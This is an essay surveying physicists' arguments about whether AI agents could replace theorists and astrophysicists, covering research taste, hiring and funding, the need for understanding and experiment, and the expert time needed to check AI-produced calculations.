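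Whether a model can learn taste depends partly on what the word means. Chandra and colleagues describe it as a shared, though incomplete, understanding among physicists of which problems are interesting. Decades of papers, reviews and citations record that understanding, so a model could plausibly learn to predict which problems specialists would like. Ginsberg objects that a model that did this perfectly would recommend what the field already values. For him, taste means being right when the consensus is wrong. That is much harder to train because there are few examples and each may take decades to judge, whereas a program can check a calculation in seconds and repeat the exercise thousands of times.

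A computer search sometimes does better when it isn't guided by a researcher's sense of which ideas are promising. For example, a program designing a gravitational-wave detector added an extra ring that the physicist Rana Adhikari would have dismissed. But a simulator could score every design in that case, and most research questions don't come with a way to score the answers.

Thais and colleagues borrow a related distinction from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In "normal science", researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework. Occasionally, new phenomena force them to change the framework. They say that AI may greatly speed up the first kind of work, but that the essence of physics lies in the second. Even if they are right, this would protect few jobs, because most physicists spend most of their careers on normal science.

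Taste seems more like a skill that nobody has yet managed to train in AI than a lasting barrier. The people who report that AI lacks taste do not claim it always will, and nobody has identified a reason why AI could not learn it in principle. But feedback on taste is slow, which is a good reason to expect slower progress than in calculation.

### Grants, hiring and funding cuts

Von Hippel replied to Kaplan in 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*. For the sake of argument, he accepts that AI could write papers at Witten's level within three years, and asks who would then lose their job. Witten wouldn't, because he is retired and has no salary to cut. Von Hippel doesn't expect universities to cut posts as a direct result either, because they aren't trying to get the most research for their money. They have separate budgets for staff and equipment, they choose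 new staff based on what their current researchers find promising, and they like to hire people who can win grants, which an AI can't apply for.

Cuts could come much earlier for the same reason. Von Hippel says that when organisations already want to reduce spending, they commission reports to justify it and do not much care whether the estimates are sound. They can already cite AI as a justification, whatever it can do. So theorists might lose their posts before AI can do their work, or keep them long after it can.

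He expects physicists' own use of AI to spread unevenly too, with some subfields banning it and others rewarding it. Rich enthusiasts may pay for their own AI physicists, but these will work on topics their backers have heard of. He has a potential conflict of interest because he has done writing work for one such enthusiast, whose foundation is trying to build an AI physicist.

This argument is stronger for professors than for junior researchers. A university may be slow to abolish a permanent post, but a professor with a grant decides every few years whether to hire another postdoc. In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), A. R. Rao of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai predicts that postdoc jobs will most likely disappear and that PhD students will follow. Rao reasons that professors hire juniors mainly for routine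 work. If AI can do that work, professors have no reason to hire juniors, who have no reason to accept years of insecurity. Junior researchers would instead train on the job, in university posts that could become permanent.

Rao welcomes this. He compares the present system to a street gang whose foot soldiers accept low pay because they hope to become leaders. He assumes that astrophysicists now write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics, though he admits both assumptions are extreme. In his picture, the quality of the papers AI can produce rises with time, but beyond some level only people can write them.

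The quality of paper that AI can write matters a great deal for jobs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the lowest quality is 1 and the share of papers above any given quality is one divided by the square of that quality. If AI can write every paper up to quality 5, only 4% still need a person. If it improves to 7, about 2% do. A lasting human advantage could therefore support only a small profession.

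Some of Rao's evidence is weak. He cites a single-author paper by Nicholas White about the X-ray source Cygnus X-3 as proof that an astronomer can now do serious work without students or postdocs. But White credits Gemini and ChatGPT only with help in editing and formatting, which is not the work Rao expects them to take over. Rao's plan also needs universities to give promising beginners a job before they have done any research. Thais and colleagues warn that physics may collapse if the field neglects the years in which students become independent researchers.

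A fall in the number of research jobs wouldn't prove that AI could do the work. In 2012 the particle physicist Adam Falkowski predicted a steady loss of jobs in his field because he saw no way to search for heavier particles. Cesarotti and others told Wolchover that the field has kept shrinking as hiring committees and graduate students choose other subjects. AI competes with physics for talent, as Kaplan's career shows, but the decline began well before a model could do a physicist's calculations. Young astronomers in the United States also face cuts to science funding and threats to foreign students' visas.

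### Understanding and contact with nature

In September 2025, a visiting speaker at New York University had an AI system called Denario generate papers on the screen behind him while he told an audience of mostly graduate students that graduate students were no longer needed. According to Sokol, one of them, Matthew Daunt, told the astrophysicist David Hogg "I'm not cattle" in a meeting right after the talk.

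The incident led Hogg (2026) to write *Why do we do astrophysics?*, which argues that people are always the purpose of research and never just a means to it. A supervisor should give a student a task because the student will benefit, so it misses the point to say that a model does the task better. Hogg also argues that astrophysics has no "clinical value", meaning that nothing practical depends on its results. Nobody's life changes if the universe is 13.79 billion years old rather than 13.77 billion. His one exception is the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

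He argues that astrophysicists do astrophysics because they want to do it, rather than to find out the answers. Anyone who can earn a PhD in the subject, he says, could earn far more in finance and get the answers sooner by paying several astrophysicists to work on the same questions. Handing the work to a machine would therefore take away the thing astrophysicists want.

This shows that answers aren't the only motive, but they may still matter. Someone can want to know how galaxies form and also want to be the person who works it out. Garraffo told Sokol that she loves "to chase the truth", and that astronomers should use any tool that leads to it faster. She said that hiding the truth so that people can feel they have discovered it would be "very narcissistic, in a way".

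Hogg qualifies his argument by saying that, in sciences that can help people, it may be debatable whether results should come first. A patient with leukaemia presumably cares more about whether a drug works than about who thought of it. Even in astrophysics, he regards public funding as a gift that researchers must not waste, so he doesn't think they can ignore a model that does something important efficiently. He rejects both unrestricted use of AI and a ban, and admits that a sensible middle policy will be hard to design.

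Sarah Demers is more confident. "Human physics is not over," she told Quanta Magazine. She finds that physicists agree most strongly that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for its contents. They disagree about how much of a model's inner workings an author must understand, but the author must have some way to validate the model's output. She is open to dropping old skills and gives the example of German, which some American physics PhD programmes once required so that students could read important papers. She objects to the AI companies, but her group has government funding to experiment with AI agents.

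Her rule is hard to follow if an answer is too complicated for any author to understand. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that we can't or don't understand. Thais and colleagues point out that physicists already accept some methods they can't fully interpret. For many materials, for example, they want an efficient numerical solution to the equations more than an explanatory formula. How much understanding they need varies by subfield.

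Experiments make this easier to accept, because a laboratory can test a prediction even if nobody understands where it came from. The need for experiments also limits what pure thought can achieve. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute, told the New York Times that theories have to be tested against nature, since a theory can be entirely consistent and still not describe it. In October, her institute announced an initiative to speed up physics with AI.

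Neither experiments nor proof checkers can currently confirm a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Huxiu explains that a machine able to observe the relevant effects is far beyond current technology, so an AI could produce any number of consistent theories that nobody can test. One researcher has already used GPT-6 Astra to work out a new proposal that cannot be confirmed in either way. If Schwartz is right that a theory of quantum gravity may be beyond human understanding, physicists might not be able to judge it by its reasoning either.

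Von Hippel doubts that AI will change this soon. People accept quantum mechanics partly because transistors depend on it, and general relativity partly because satellite navigation does. A deeper theory would matter only at enormous energies, so it would have no everyday use to confirm it. Mitchell Porter, a reader of his blog, replied that such a theory might predict constants that physicists now have to measure, such as the masses of particles. Those predictions would test the theory without a new collider. But Thais and colleagues note that a prediction is the strongest evidence when it comes before the measurement. A model that already has the values could produce a theory to fit them.

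### Where the positions part

People on the same side of this dispute often disagree about the reasons, because several separate questions are involved.

One question in the dispute is whether checking a result will continue to take less time than producing it. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to do a calculation by hand and eight hours to check an agent's version, and the check always catches mistakes. If the agent is right half the time, the expert has to check two answers on average to get a correct one, which takes 16 hours.

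| How often the agent is right | Expert hours per correct result |
|---|---|
| 98% | 8 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 27% | 30 |
| 20% | 40 |

The hours are invented, but GPT-6 Astra did score 98% on the unpublished theory problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 did have a 27% pass rate on whole projects. At 20%, the expert might as well do the calculation by hand. Real checks also miss errors, as Schwartz found with the jet functions.

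A favourable ratio is not enough for full replacement, because the AI would also have to do the checking. Agents that validate results with the same assumption that produced them are not ready for that. Hogg adds that checking also burdens researchers who never use AI. They have a duty to cite relevant work but can't cite what they don't trust, so they have to verify every doubtful paper in their area.

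Another disagreement is about who chooses the problems, and a fairly cheap experiment would help. Specialists could read research questions from agents and from experienced physicists, without knowing the source of each, and say which ones they would spend a year on. If they chose the agents' questions as often as the physicists', it would be hard to maintain that models lack the field's shared taste in problems. The test would not settle whether agents can recognize worthwhile questions that the consensus overlooks, since the judges would share that consensus.

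Whether AI raises or lowers the demand for experts depends partly on how much more research funders want. If AI halves the expert time each paper takes, the same people can write twice as many. A funder who wants twice as many papers will keep them all, but one who wants the same number needs only half of them. High-energy theorists already produce papers faster than their readers would like, which is a bad sign for those valued mainly for their output. Kagan-Kans raises the more hopeful possibility that physicists will calculate less, at least for a while, and return to older, more conceptual ways of working.

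Experimenters may be in a stronger position, because more theories would give them more to test. Schwartz said that AI could give the world 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. They would all have to share the same few machines to test their theories. American physicists hope to build a collider for muons, heavier relatives of electrons, which would take roughly 30 years and cost $10 billion to $20 billion. Kaplan answers that AI will build the colliders too, but that depends on money, construction and robots, all of which are hard to predict from a model's skill at theory.

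Two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether to welcome the result, because no experiment can settle what science is for. Garraffo, who wants the truth by the fastest route, also told Sokol that her ideal would be for AI to become strong enough to solve her black-hole problem and then stop improving, leaving people to ask the questions and enjoy working out what the answers mean. Her deputy, Rafael Martínez-Galarza, uses Claude to write code and build models of the Sun. He said he could turn much of what he discusses with his students into prompts and get the results faster, but he asked whether he wanted that.
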